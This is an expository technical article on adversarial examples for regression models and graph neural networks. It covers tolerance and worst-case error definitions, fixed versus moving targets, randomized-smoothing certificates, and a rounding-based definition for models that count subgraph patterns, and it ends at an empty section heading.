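# Adversarial examples for regression models and graph-structured inputs

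## Adversarial examples, discrete targets and graphs

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually only slightly, to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. Much of the research developed around image classifiers, which assign a picture to one of a fixed list of categories. In the standard illustration, a network correctly labels a photograph as a panda. An attacker then adds noise too faint for a person to see, and the network labels the result a gibbon. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) reproduces the picture and notes that the noise is too small for an ordinary 8-bit image file to store.

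Researchers have since extended the idea of adversarial examples to regression, where a model outputs a number instead of a category, and to graph-structured input, where the model receives a network of connected items, such as the atoms of a molecule or the accounts on a social media site. The original definition fits neither setting well, for different reasons.

### The definition for classifiers

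A textbook version comes from Petersen and Zech (2024), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*. Write $x$ for the clean input (the original, before any attack) and $x'$ for the changed one. Let $h$ be the trained classifier and $g$ the ground truth, meaning the label a person would give. Then $x'$ is an adversarial example to $x$ when three conditions hold:

1. $x'$ lies within a small distance $\delta$ of $x$.
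2. $g$ assigns $x$ and $x'$ the same label.
3. $h(x) = g(x)$ but $h(x') \neq g(x')$: the classifier is right before the change and wrong after it.

Their ground truth also includes a label for meaningless inputs, such as an image of static that shows no animal, and condition 2 excludes these inputs.

Other authors define the term more broadly. Goodfellow, who coined it, observed in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) that the field had no standard definition. He preferred to include any input that an attacker designs to cause a mistake, with no requirement that it be a small change to an existing input. *SoK* (Fenaux and Kerschbaum, 2024), a study of attacks on image classifiers, also starts from crafted inputs in general, and calls an input "grounded" only if an attacker builds it from a benign original. Work on regression and graphs nearly always concerns grounded inputs. The attacker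 starts with a clean input and chooses a changed version from the perturbation set, which contains all the changed inputs allowed.

The classifier definition relies mainly on two assumptions. The first is that a changed prediction is an error. Attackers rarely check all three conditions because it is simpler to run the model on both inputs and look for different labels. The second is that a small change keeps the true label. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) related the two assumptions in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*. If the model is right on the clean input ("initial correctness") and nearby inputs share a true label ("truth proximity"), then a different prediction on the changed input must be a mistake, but neither condition is enough alone.

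For images, researchers have mostly assumed truth proximity. *Adversarial Gain* (2018), which collects published definitions, quotes an early one that treats it as obvious that a small perturbation cannot change what object a picture shows. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) instead makes an unchanged true label part of the definition, so a change that alters the true label is never adversarial. If the model already misclassifies $x$, the same paper counts a change of zero as an adversarial perturbation, while Petersen and Zech's textbook excludes this case.

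Diochnos and colleagues found three standards in the literature for judging whether the prediction on a changed input is wrong: the model's old prediction, the old true label, and the new true label. The three agree for a picture of a panda, but they can differ widely on other tasks. Suppose the true answer is "yes" only if ten particular yes-or-no features are all switched on, and a model has learned this rule perfectly. Measured against the new true label, no attack on the model can succeed. Measured against the old prediction, Diochnos and colleagues' formula gives a robustness of about five, meaning that on random inputs an attacker needs to flip about five features on average to change the prediction. Those flips count as a successful attack even though they also change the true answer, so the new prediction is correct.

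This is a good argument for using the new true label, but changed inputs usually have no labels, as *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) notes. That paper uses the old label instead. Comparing against the new label is often impossible unless a program can work out the new answer exactly.

### When the output is a number

The taxonomy of attacks on machine learning by NIST (2025), the US standards institute, distinguishes classification, where a model predicts one of several discrete labels, from regression, where it predicts a continuous quantity. Predicting house prices is a typical regression task. *Countering adversarial evasion in regression analysis* (2025) describes a seller who supplies false details about a property so that a valuation model will support a higher asking price.

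The first assumption fits regression poorly, because almost any change to the input changes a numerical output, so a changed output is not necessarily an error. Suppose the seller rounds the floor area up slightly and the valuation goes from 412,000 to 412,300. Few people would call that a successful attack, since the valuation ought to rise if the house really were that much larger. A classifier has a built-in threshold that regression lacks. Balda and colleagues (2018), in *Perturbation Analysis of Learning Algorithms*, note that even the largest disturbance an attacker can cause at a classifier's output may not change the class, whereas an attack on a regression model simply makes the disturbance as large as possible. How large the disturbance must be to count as a successful attack remains open, and *Cauchy-Schwarz Divergence Information Bottleneck for Regression* (2024) states that regression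 has no formal definition of an adversarial attack. Researchers have proposed tolerances and worst-case errors to fill the gap, and *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) discusses keeping predictions within safe margins in navigation and medical imaging.

Discrete targets are numerical quantities that take only separate values. Examples are counts, such as the number of rings of atoms in a molecule, and ordered grades, such as a wine score in whole points. A discrete target does not fit neatly into either half of NIST's division. It has an exactly right answer, as a category does, but its values also have an order and a distance, so predicting 3 when the truth is 2 is a smaller mistake than predicting 30. The model also usually outputs an unrounded number, such as 2.4, and people can reasonably disagree about whether that is right. Campi, Gosch and colleagues (2023) attack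 models that count small patterns inside graphs, and call this task integer regression, in *Expressivity of Graph Neural Networks Through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness*.

Attacks also differ in when they happen. In a poisoning attack, the attacker tampers with the training data before the model learns from it. In an evasion attack, the attacker changes an input at test time, when the model is already trained and fixed. The seller who gives a false floor area is carrying out an evasion attack, while adding fake sales to the valuation model's training data would be poisoning. *Robustly Reliable Learning for Regression* (2026) seeks guarantees for individual predictions when the training set is corrupt. The distinction also applies to graphs, where *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (2026) defines evasion as training on the clean graph and predicting on the perturbed one. Adversarial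 examples, as defined by the three conditions above, belong to evasion because the conditions compare one fixed model's predictions on two inputs.

### Graphs and graph neural networks

A graph consists of nodes and edges that join pairs of nodes. In a molecule, the nodes are atoms and the edges are bonds. A computer can store the edges in an adjacency matrix, a square table with one row and one column per node. The table holds a 1 where two nodes share an edge and a 0 elsewhere. When edges have no direction, the table is symmetric, so adding an edge changes two entries. Nodes may also have features, such as an atom's chemical element.

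Models can make node-level predictions, such as whether an account belongs to a fraudster, or graph-level predictions about a whole graph, such as whether a molecule is toxic, how soluble it is, or how many triangles a graph contains. Attack research has concentrated on node-level classification. Günnemann reports in *Graph Neural Networks* that most robustness studies dealt with classifying nodes, and Kohli and Sikdar (2026), in *PEANUT*, still describe graph-level regression as comparatively underexplored.

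A graph neural network (GNN) computes its predictions from the nodes, edges and features. Most GNNs do so by message passing, for which Chen, Villar and colleagues (2020), in *Can Graph Neural Networks Count Substructures?*, give the general form. Each node $i$ starts with a vector $h_i^{(0)}$, usually its features. In every round it gathers a message from each of its neighbours $\mathcal{N}(i)$ and updates its own vector:

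$$m_i^{(t+1)} = \sum_{j \in \mathcal{N}(i)} M_t\big(h_i^{(t)}, h_j^{(t)}, e_{i,j}\big), \qquad h_i^{(t+1)} = U_t\big(h_i^{(t)}, m_i^{(t+1)}\big).$$

Here $e_{i,j}$ is the feature of the edge between $i$ and $j$, if the edge has one, and training can adjust the functions $M_t$ and $U_t$. For a graph-level prediction, a readout function combines the final vectors of all the nodes into a single output. Bahi (2026) explains in *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* that after $k$ rounds, a node's vector reflects everything up to $k$ steps away.

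In a toy version, four nodes form a ring, with edges 1–2, 2–3, 3–4 and 4–1. Every node starts with the value 1 and adds its neighbours' values to its own in each round, and the readout sums all the nodes' values. Each node holds 3 after the first round and 9 after the second, so the output is 36. With the diagonal 1–3 added, nodes 1 and 3 hold 14 after two rounds, nodes 2 and 4 hold 11, and the output is 50. Nodes 2 and 4 gained no edge, but their values rose with their neighbours' values. Because of this interdependence, which Günnemann lists among the special difficulties of graphs, an attacker can change the prediction for a node without touching that node.

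The second assumption, that a small change keeps the true label, is harder to check for graphs than for images because nobody can confirm it by looking. A person can see that the noisy panda is still a panda, but not whether removing five edges from a network of several thousand nodes changes the true label. It is hard even to say when two graphs are similar. Most studies cap the number of edges an attacker may change and treat any change within the cap as preserving the label. Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023) object in *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* that this leaves the assumption implicit and unchecked.

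### Counting patterns in a four-node ring

Counting tasks are useful here because the true answer is exactly defined, once it is clear which kind of subgraph is being counted. A subgraph consists of some of a graph's nodes and some of the edges between them. An induced subgraph must include *every* edge that the graph has between the chosen nodes. Counting a pattern means counting the subgraphs, or the induced subgraphs, that have its shape. Every induced subgraph is also a subgraph, so the induced count is never larger than the subgraph count.

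The 4-cycle (four nodes in a ring) shows the difference. The other patterns below are the triangle and the chordal cycle (a 4-cycle with one diagonal). Campi and colleagues present their main results for the same three patterns.

| Graph | Edges | Triangles | 4-cycles, as subgraphs | 4-cycles, induced | Chordal cycles, induced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Ring plus diagonal 1–3 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
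| Ring minus edge 3–4 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The ring contains no triangles and one induced 4-cycle. Adding the diagonal 1–3 creates two triangles, one on nodes 1, 2 and 3 and the other on nodes 1, 3 and 4. The 4-cycle is still a subgraph because its four edges remain, but it is no longer induced. The induced subgraph on those four nodes now includes the diagonal, which makes it a chordal cycle.

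Deleting the ring edge 3–4 instead leaves a chain of three edges. For a model that counts triangles, the true answer is still 0, so if the prediction jumps to 1, the model is wrong by any standard, as in the panda example. For a model that counts induced 4-cycles, the same deletion changes the true answer from 1 to 0, so the prediction should also drop to 0, and staying at 1 is an error. Whether a change preserves the label therefore depends as much on the quantity being predicted as on the size of the change.

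A small edit to a graph can change the answer a lot. A new edge creates one triangle for every neighbour its two endpoints share, so joining two nodes with twenty shared neighbours adds twenty triangles.

Ordinary message-passing networks have trouble counting patterns such as triangles even without an attack. A ring of six nodes contains no triangles, but if all nodes start from the same value, the network gives it the same output as a graph made of two separate triangles. Every node in both graphs has exactly two neighbours, so every node goes through the same updates. Chen and colleagues proved that message-passing networks cannot count the induced copies of any connected pattern with three or more nodes. Campi and colleagues therefore attacked more powerful architectures, which can in theory count at least triangles.

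Anyone attacking a regression model that takes graphs as input must first decide what counts as a successful attack, because the numerical output will change anyway and the true answer may change with it. They must also decide which changes to the graph to allow. They could allow any edit below a certain size, only edits that leave the true answer unchanged, or also edits that change it in a way they can calculate.

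## Measuring attacks on continuous outputs by tolerance or worst-case error

In regression, a changed output is not in itself an error, so researchers mainly score attacks in one of two ways. They can set a tolerance and count an attack as successful only if it pushes the output beyond that tolerance, or they can report the largest error an attacker could cause, without defining success. $x$ and $x'$ are defined as before, $f$ is the model, $f^*$ is the true function and $y$ is the true answer for $x$.

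### Pushing the output past a tolerance

A tolerance normally comes from the application, because the model's mathematics doesn't determine how much error is acceptable. For example, an error of a few degrees in a steering angle may be harmless on an empty road but dangerous beside a lorry.

*Are Self-Driving Cars Secure?* (2019) defined a successful attack by turning the problem into classification. For neural networks that predict a steering angle, the study used a threshold angle, chosen on the advice of domain experts, to replace each prediction with a label: "right" above the threshold, "left" below its negative, and "straight" in between. An attack succeeds if it changes the label. The drawback is that success depends on where the clean prediction lies. If the threshold were 10 degrees, a change from 9.9 to 10.1 would count, while a change from −9 to 9 would not. The study also attacked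 networks that output the angle itself, and for these it used squared error with no threshold.

A tolerance on the distance moved avoids this problem. Meng, Lin and colleagues (2019), in *White-Box Target Attack for EEG-Based BCI Regression Problems*, worked with models that estimate a person's drowsiness or reaction time from an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity. They defined a targeted attack as the smallest change that lifts the output at least $t$ above the true answer:

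$$\min_{x'} \|x'-x\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') - y \ge t.$$

An attacker who wants a lower output looks for an input $x'$ such that $f(x') \le y - t$. An attack that made a tired driver look alert could stop a monitoring system from recommending a break.

Meng and colleagues adapted two attacks on classifiers. The first, by Carlini and Wagner, minimises the size of the change plus a penalty that stays positive until the classifier outputs the class the attacker wants. For a classifier, the penalty compares the wanted class's score with the highest score among the other classes. The regression version replaces it with

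$$\max\{f(x) + t - f(x'),\, 0\},$$

which reaches zero once the output has risen by $t$. A binary search adjusts the weight on the penalty to keep the change small. The second attack takes a series of small steps. At each step it moves every input value by a fixed amount in whichever direction reduces the same penalty, and it caps the total change to each value.

The drowsiness data came from 15 people in a driving experiment, with about 1,000 samples each, and the reaction-time data came from 17 people, with 465 to 843 trials each. The researchers attacked a linear model (ridge regression) and a small neural network. They set $t = 0.2$, while the models' average clean outputs ranged from about 0.24 to 0.54. Nearly every attack succeeded. On a neural network trained and tested on the same person's driving data, the adapted Carlini–Wagner attack reached its target on 99.94% of inputs with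 a change of Euclidean length 0.59, and the stepwise attack reached it on 99.54% with a change of length 1.73. Random noise of length 1.87 never succeeded and left the average output unchanged to four decimal places. Changes computed against one model also shifted the outputs of the other.

The definition compares the new output with the true answer $y$, but the penalty and the success rate compare it with the clean prediction $f(x)$. If the true answer is 0.5 and the clean prediction is 0.3, an attack that raises the prediction to 0.5 counts as a success even though it makes the model exactly right. This could easily happen in the study, because the models' root-mean-square clean error on people who were not in the training data was between 0.21 and 0.24, which is more than the tolerance.

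The attacks made predictions worse overall, but by less than a success rate near 100% might suggest. For the linear model on unseen drivers, the Carlini–Wagner version raised the root-mean-square error from 0.221 to 0.298. Adding 0.2 to every output would produce about the same error if the clean errors averaged zero, since $\sqrt{0.221^2 + 0.2^2} \approx 0.298$. Scoring against $y$ would have a different drawback, because any clean prediction already 0.2 too high would count as a success before any attack.

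In *An Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Autonomous Driving Models*, Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2020) tested five attack methods and four defences on driving regression networks, and concluded that these networks are highly vulnerable, much as classifiers are. A success rate for a regression attack means little without its tolerance. With a smaller tolerance, the same changes to the same inputs succeed at least as often, so rates from a brain-signal study and a driving study are not comparable.

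### The largest error in the perturbation set

The second approach accepts that regression has no built-in threshold or, in the words of *Perturbation Analysis of Learning Algorithms*, "no natural margin". Instead of counting successes, researchers measure the largest error over the perturbation set, here all changes $\delta$ of size at most $\varepsilon$:

$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} |y - f(x+\delta)|.$$

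For a linear model, $f(x) = w \cdot x$, this has an exact formula. The error after a change $\delta$ is

$$|y - w\cdot(x+\delta)| = |(y - w\cdot x) - w\cdot\delta|.$$

The first part is the clean error, which the attacker cannot alter. The second part, $w\cdot\delta$, depends on the attacker's choice. Its largest possible value is $\varepsilon\|w\|_*$, where the *dual norm* $\|w\|_*$ is by definition the largest value of $w\cdot a$ over all $a$ of size at most 1. Flipping the sign of $\delta$ flips the sign of $w\cdot\delta$, so the attacker can always choose a direction that adds to the clean error. The worst error is therefore

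$$|y - w\cdot x| + \varepsilon\|w\|_*.$$

The dual norm depends on how the perturbation set measures size. Take $w = (3,4)$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$:

- If $\varepsilon$ limits the Euclidean length of the change, the dual norm is the Euclidean length of $w$, which is 5, and the attacker adds 0.5 to the error.
- If each coordinate may change by up to $\varepsilon$, the dual norm is $3 + 4 = 7$, and the attacker adds 0.7.
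- If $\varepsilon$ limits the sum of the absolute changes, the best plan is to spend it all on the coordinate with the larger weight, which adds 0.4.

The formula also helps explain why random noise had so little effect in the EEG study. In $d$ dimensions, a random change of length $\varepsilon$ typically moves a linear output by about $\varepsilon\|w\|_2/\sqrt{d}$, because most of the change points in directions that do not affect the output. An attacker puts the whole change into the direction that moves the output most.

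Over a small enough region, a neural network is approximately linear, and the gradient of its output plays the role of $w$. *Perturbation Analysis of Learning Algorithms* uses this approximation to build attacks. When each coordinate may change by up to $\varepsilon$, the best change under the approximation moves every coordinate by exactly $\varepsilon$, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. The paper's attacks disturbed both networks that colour black-and-white images and autoencoders, which compress an input and reconstruct it. The approximation is not exact for a real network, so an attack may miss the worst change, and the error it finds is a lower bound on the worst error.

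If the tolerance and worst-case approaches use the same perturbation set and true answer, the success rate is the share of inputs whose worst error is at least the tolerance $t$. Worst-case studies usually report the average worst error instead, which can rank models differently. Suppose one model has a worst error of 0.5 on each of ten inputs, and another has a worst error of 5 on one input and zero on the other nine. Both average 0.5. At a tolerance of 0.3, the first model fails on every input and the second on one in ten. At a tolerance of 1, the first never fails, while the second still fails on one in ten. The success rate is more informative when the application has a real safety limit to use as the tolerance, since otherwise the result depends on an arbitrary choice.

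### When the true answer moves with the input

So far the true answer has stayed at $y$ while the input changed. Now suppose that the model with $w = (3,4)$ is perfect, so that $f^*(x) = 3x_1 + 4x_2$ everywhere. If the attacker picks $\delta = (0.06, 0.08)$, which has length 0.1, the model's output and the true answer both rise by $3(0.06) + 4(0.08) = 0.5$. The error is 0.5 when measured against the old true answer but zero against the new one. No other change to the input can produce an error against the new true answer, because the model is right about every input.

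Measuring error against the original answer can also miss real errors. Suppose a model always outputs the same number, and that number is the right answer for $x$. No attack can change the output, so its worst-case error against the original answer is zero. But a perturbation can change the true answer by 0.5, and the output is then off by 0.5.

| Output on the changed input compared with | Worst error, perfect model | Worst error, constant model |
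|---|---|---|
| Old true answer | 0.5 | 0 |
| Model's own clean prediction | 0.5 | 0 |
| New true answer | 0 | 0.5 |

The same derivation as before gives the general linear case. If the true weights are $v$ and the model's are $w$, the worst error against the new true answer is

$$|(v-w)\cdot x| + \varepsilon\|v-w\|_*.$$

The error an attack adds grows with the size of the model's weights if the target is held fixed, and with the distance between the model's weights and the true ones if the target changes with the input. Training a model to do well on the fixed-target measure may therefore flatten a slope that should be there.

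The right target depends on what the attacker changes. The house seller who enters a false floor area does not change the house, so its correct valuation is still $y$. Likewise, adding a disturbance to an EEG recording does not make the driver any less drowsy. But if the seller actually builds an extension, the correct valuation changes too. The same applies when a model counts patterns in a graph, because changing the graph can change the correct count.

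Sometimes the original output is impossible for the altered input. Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction*, discuss this problem in models that predict a vehicle's path from its recent movements. Earlier attacks altered those movements and compared the new prediction with the path the vehicle had originally taken. A vehicle with the altered history might be physically unable to follow that path, and a model that still predicted it would be wrong. Schumann and colleagues therefore constrained their attacks to keep the vehicle's movement physically feasible and preserve its original behaviour.

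### What the fixed-target theorems show

Most of the statistical theory from 2024 to 2026 holds the target fixed, and some of its best-known conclusions depend on that choice.

Bahmani (2025), in *A Fundamental Accuracy—Robustness Trade-off in Regression and Classification*, compares the model's output with $Y$, the old observed answer, which may include random noise. Let $R(f)$ be the ordinary expected loss, with loss equal to half the squared error, and let $R_\varepsilon(f)$ be the expected adversarial loss against the same $Y$. Bahmani proves that

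$$R(f) + R_\varepsilon(f) \ge \tfrac{1}{6}\,\mathbb{E}\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}|f(X+\delta) - f(X)|^2.$$

The right-hand side measures how much the output can change within the perturbation set. If every accurate model's output changes a lot, no model can keep both losses low. The perfect model above has an ordinary loss of 0 and an adversarial loss of $0.5^2/2 = 0.125$, so its total satisfies the bound's minimum of $0.5^2/6 \approx 0.042$.

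For linear regression with uncorrelated inputs of unit variance, Bahmani also finds roughly where the conflict begins. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the noise in the answers, and let $\varepsilon$ limit the Euclidean length of the change. Once $\varepsilon$ is much larger than $\sigma/\|v\|_2$, a model cannot have an adversarial loss close to the best ordinary loss, unless the answers are mostly noise. An attacker can then shift the output by as much as $\varepsilon\|v\|_2$, which is much larger than the noise. With $v = (3,4)$ and $\sigma = 1$, the threshold is 0.2, up to a constant factor.

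This conflict would disappear if the target moved with the true function, because the true function would then make no error beyond the noise on any changed input, however large $\varepsilon$ was. The theorem is correct, but it describes a trade-off between accuracy and *stability*. This is a trade-off between accuracy and correctness under attack only if the attack does not change the true answer.

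Peng and Yang (2025), in *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression*, ask how small any method can make the adversarial loss when it must learn the true function from $n$ noisy examples. They fix the target at $f^*(X)$, the noise-free answer for the clean input. Inputs have $d$ dimensions, and a number $\beta$ describes the smoothness of the true function, with $\beta = 1$ meaning roughly that its slope is bounded. For squared error, the best achievable rate in the worst case over such functions is

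$$\varepsilon^{2\min(1,\beta)} + n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+d)}.$$

The first term is the error added by the attack, and the second is the usual error from learning with limited data. In one dimension with $\beta = 1$ and 1,000 examples, the second term is 0.01, leaving out constants. An attack with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ also adds 0.01. With a million examples, the learning term drops to 0.0001 but the attack term stays at 0.01, so further data would hardly reduce the total.

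An inequality in their proof shows where the attack term comes from. For a learned function $\hat f$,

$$|\hat f(X') - f^*(X)| \le |\hat f(X') - f^*(X')| + |f^*(X') - f^*(X)|.$$

The first part on the right is the model's error against the new true answer, and the second is the movement of the true answer, which no learning method can reduce. With a moving target, only the first part counts. Peng and Yang also give the rate for the largest error anywhere in the input space, which goes to zero as data accumulates if there is no attack. This error is at least as large as the moving-target error, so the moving-target error also goes to zero, for any $\varepsilon$. Whether more data can eventually bring the error under attack to zero therefore depends on the choice of target.

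A second result holds under either choice. Modern neural networks often fit their training data almost perfectly, noise included, and earlier theory had shown that a method can do this and still achieve the optimal ordinary error rate. Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, prove that fitting the data this way increases error under attack. They again fix the target at $f^*(X)$. A model that fits every training point exactly reproduces the noise at each one, so an attacker can move the input to the training point within reach that has the largest noise. When few training points are in reach, the extra loss is of order $n\varepsilon^d$, which is roughly the number of points in reach. When many are in reach, the loss grows with the logarithm of that number, so a larger training set makes the model less robust.

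Peng and Yang prove that this penalty is unavoidable by using a true function that is zero everywhere. Changing the input doesn't change the true answer, so the moving-target measure has the same penalty. The penalty depends on noise in the training answers and is zero if those answers are exact, as the count of a pattern in a graph can be.

The simulations compared a standard curve-fitting method (local polynomial regression) with a version that passes through every training point, using inputs between −2 and 2. For the true function $x + \cos(3x)$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, increasing the training set from 80 to 300 examples cut the standard method's median adversarial loss from 0.191 to 0.121. The exact-fitting version's loss rose from 1.233 to 2.246. On average, an attacker can reach about 4 training points in the smaller set and 15 in the larger one, so the largest noise within reach tends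 to be bigger in the larger set.

They also trained a neural network to predict fuel economy from a car's weight and horsepower, using 300 cars for training and 92 for testing. Between 30 and 1,000 rounds of training, the ordinary test error rose by 14%, from 0.595 to 0.681. With both inputs free to change by up to a tenth of their range, the adversarial loss more than doubled, from 1.313 to 3.042. This loss compares predictions for the altered inputs with the observed fuel economy of the unaltered car, although a heavier car would use more fuel. Some of the loss therefore comes from predictions that change as they should, but that part is the same at both stages of training, so it cannot explain the increase.

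### Certified bounds from noisy copies of the input

An attack that fails does not prove that a model is safe, because a better attack might succeed. A *certificate* gives a bound that holds for every change up to a certain size. The main way to get one for a large network is randomized smoothing, which runs the model on many copies of the input with random noise added and combines the outputs. With averaging, the smoothed model is

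$$\bar f(x) = \mathbb{E}[f(x+e)], \qquad e \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I),$$

where $\sigma$ is now the standard deviation of the noise added to each input value. A sharp spike in $f$ affects only a few of the noisy copies, so it largely averages out.

*Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* looks for the largest radius $R$ such that $|\bar f(x+\delta) - \bar f(x)| \le t$ for every $\delta$ of Euclidean length up to $R$. This brings back the tolerance, but now as a guarantee. The simplest version needs only $C$, the variance of the outputs on the noisy copies:

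$$R = \sigma\sqrt{\log(1 + t^2/C)}.$$

Outputs that vary little under noise give a large radius. The paper improves on this by also using $G$, the gradient of the smoothed model, which bounds the shift at distance $R$ by

$$\sqrt{C - \sigma^2\|G\|^2}\,\sqrt{e^{R^2/\sigma^2} - 1 - R^2/\sigma^2} + R\|G\|.$$

For the linear model with $w = (3,4)$, the formula that uses the gradient certifies a larger radius than the simple one. Averaging leaves a linear function unchanged, so an input change of length 0.1 can still move the output by up to 0.5. For a tolerance of 0.5 and $\sigma = 0.1$, the variance is $C = 0.01 \times 25 = 0.25$, and the simple formula certifies a radius of $0.1\sqrt{\log 2} \approx 0.083$. In the second formula, $C$ equals $\sigma^2\|G\|^2$, so the first term vanishes and the bound reduces to $5R$, which gives the correct radius of 0.1.

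The paper tested the method on a network that predicts the rotation angle of a handwritten digit, using 100 test images and a tolerance of 10 degrees. With each method at its best noise level, the mean certified radius was 0.210 in normalised pixel units, compared with 0.090 for a version without the gradient and 0.120 for an earlier method, α-smoothing. α-smoothing bounds the probability that outputs on noisy copies fall in an acceptable region, and it certified nothing for 6 of the images. The gap was wider for a model that estimates age from photographs of faces. With a tolerance of six years, the mean radius was 2.152 against 0.817, and α-smoothing certified nothing for 59 of 100 photographs.

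These certificates measure movement from the smoothed model's own clean prediction, which is practical because computing them doesn't require the true answer. But a badly wrong model can have a large radius, and a constant model would have an infinite one. The paper therefore also reports the share of digit images that have both a certified radius of at least 0.15 and a clean prediction within 10 degrees of the true angle, which was 95% for the new method and 39% for α-smoothing. For those images, the prediction on an input changed within the certified radius stays within 20 degrees of the original true angle, with up to 10 degrees from the clean error and up to 10 from the attack. If the change also altered the true angle, a bound on the error against the new angle would have to add the size of that shift.

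The guarantees are also statistical, because the software estimates the variance and gradient from a finite number of noisy copies. The experiments used a confidence level of 90%. The confidence intervals rely on an approximation that becomes exact only as the number of copies grows. The paper reports that this approximation is highly accurate from about 10,000 copies, but the age experiment used 5,000.

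Taking the median of the noisy outputs instead of the mean gives a certificate that does not require variances or gradients. *Certifiably Robust Image Watermark* (Jiang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) states the bound. If the change to the input has length below $R$, the new median must lie between the percentiles of the clean input's noisy outputs at levels $\Phi(-R/\sigma)$ and $\Phi(R/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. For $R = \sigma/2$, these are roughly the 31st and 69th percentiles. If their values are 40 and 44, no change of that size can push the median outside that range. The size of a few extreme outputs does not affect these percentiles, but it could inflate the variance in the averaging method.

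Jiang and colleagues used this bound to protect watermarks, hidden strings of bits that mark an image as AI-generated. Detection depends on the fraction of bits that a decoder recovers correctly. They found that treating this fraction as a regression output and taking its median worked better than smoothing each bit as a separate classification, because it made better use of the correlations between bits.

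Smoothing can also help without a certificate, though not reliably. Schumann and colleagues averaged vehicle path predictions over 20 noisy copies of the input and measured the average distance between predicted and actual positions. On recordings from German roundabouts, attacks that could displace a vehicle's past path by up to 1 metre raised one model's error from 0.12 to 6.34 metres. Adding noise to the recorded positions cut the error under attack to 2.71 metres but nearly tripled the clean error, to 0.34. Adding noise to the vehicle's control inputs, such as acceleration, and training the model with the same noise cut the error under attack to 1.10 metres, with a clean error of 0.38. With stronger control noise and no such training, the error under attack rose to 10.09 metres, worse than with no defence. For a second model, tested on left turns in a driving simulator, control noise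 without retraining cut the error under attack from 2.95 to 1.43 metres and left the clean error at about 1.17.

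## Judging a discrete target by its rounded prediction

A whole-number target has a natural error tolerance, because a prediction less than half a unit from the truth rounds to the right answer. For a continuous output, the tolerance has to come from the application. Campi and colleagues used rounding to define adversarial examples for models that count patterns in graphs.

### The three conditions

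Let $G$ be the clean graph, $\tilde G$ a graph from the perturbation set, and $C(\cdot)$ the true count of the pattern. The adversarial loss compares the prediction on the changed graph with the *new* true count:

$$\ell(\tilde G) = |f(\tilde G) - C(\tilde G)|.$$

On the clean graph, the same formula gives the clean error $\ell(G)$. The changed graph $\tilde G$ is an adversarial example for the model $f$ when three conditions hold:

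1. $\lfloor f(G) + 0.5 \rfloor = C(G)$: the rounded prediction is right on the clean graph.
2. $\lfloor f(\tilde G) + 0.5 \rfloor \neq C(\tilde G)$: the rounded prediction is wrong on the changed graph.
3. $\dfrac{\ell(\tilde G) - \ell(G)}{\ell(G)} > \delta$: the relative increase in error exceeds a margin $\delta$.

The brackets $\lfloor\cdot\rfloor$ mean rounding down, so adding 0.5 first gives the nearest whole number, with halves going up. Campi and colleagues set $\delta = 1$ in their experiments, which means that the error must more than double. Here are four possible attacks on a graph with a clean count of 12:

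| Prediction, before → after | New true count | Error, before → after | Rounded answer after | Relative increase | Adversarial example? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.1 → 12.6 | 12 | 0.1 → 0.6 | 13, wrong | 5 | Yes |
| 12.45 → 12.6 | 12 | 0.45 → 0.6 | 13, wrong | 0.33 | No |
| 12.1 → 12.1 | 15 | 0.1 → 2.9 | 12, wrong | 28 | Yes |
| 12.1 → 15.1 | 15 | 0.1 → 0.1 | 15, right | 0 | No |

The verdicts in the last two rows depend on using the new true count as the standard. Measuring against the model's clean prediction would reverse both, as it did for the constant and perfect models.

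### What the margin adds

Campi and colleagues included the third condition because a graph whose clean error is already close to 0.5 is too easy to attack. A prediction of 12.45, for example, needs only a tiny increase to round to 13 instead of 12.

Multiplying out the third condition gives $\ell(\tilde G) > (1+\delta)\,\ell(G)$. A wrong rounded answer already has an error of at least 0.5, so the margin adds a requirement only when the clean error exceeds

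$$\frac{0.5}{1+\delta}.$$

With $\delta = 1$, this threshold is 0.25. If the clean error is below it, any wrong rounded answer more than doubles the error. Changing the rounded answer is not enough by itself when the clean error is above the threshold. For example, if the clean prediction is 12.45 and the true count is still 12, the new prediction must rise above 12.9 or fall below 11.1 to more than double the error.

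The printed ratio has a small fault because it divides by zero when the clean prediction is exactly right. The multiplied-out version fixes this by accepting any wrong rounded answer when the clean error is zero, which is surely the intended result.

A more serious problem is that the margin sets a different standard for each model. Suppose two models both predict 12.7 on a changed graph whose true count is still 12. On the clean graph, the first predicted 12.05 and the second 12.4. The attack succeeds against the first model but not the second, whose error would have to exceed 0.8. The second model was less accurate on the clean graph and is equally wrong on the changed one, yet it counts as more robust.

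This could affect comparisons between the two architectures that Campi and colleagues attacked, PPGN and I²-GNN. Their mean clean errors on test graphs were:

| Pattern | PPGN | I²-GNN |
|---|---|---|
| Triangle | 0.014 | 0.0069 |
| 4-cycle | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Chordal cycle | 0.38 | 0.058 |

For triangles, nearly every clean error must be far below 0.25, so the margin hardly matters. For chordal cycles, the margin probably protects PPGN on a fair number of graphs and I²-GNN on very few. The means overstate this effect somewhat because they include graphs that the models got wrong, which the first condition excludes.

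One alternative is to require a fixed absolute increase in error. If the error had to grow by more than 0.3, the move from 12.1 to 12.6 would still count and the move from 12.45 to 12.6 would not. This rule works at zero clean error, and the final error it requires rises more slowly with the clean error than under $\delta = 1$. Another option is to require the same final error from every model, say at least 1. This makes comparisons between models fairer, but it doesn't show how much of the error the attack caused.

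### Large counts and crowds

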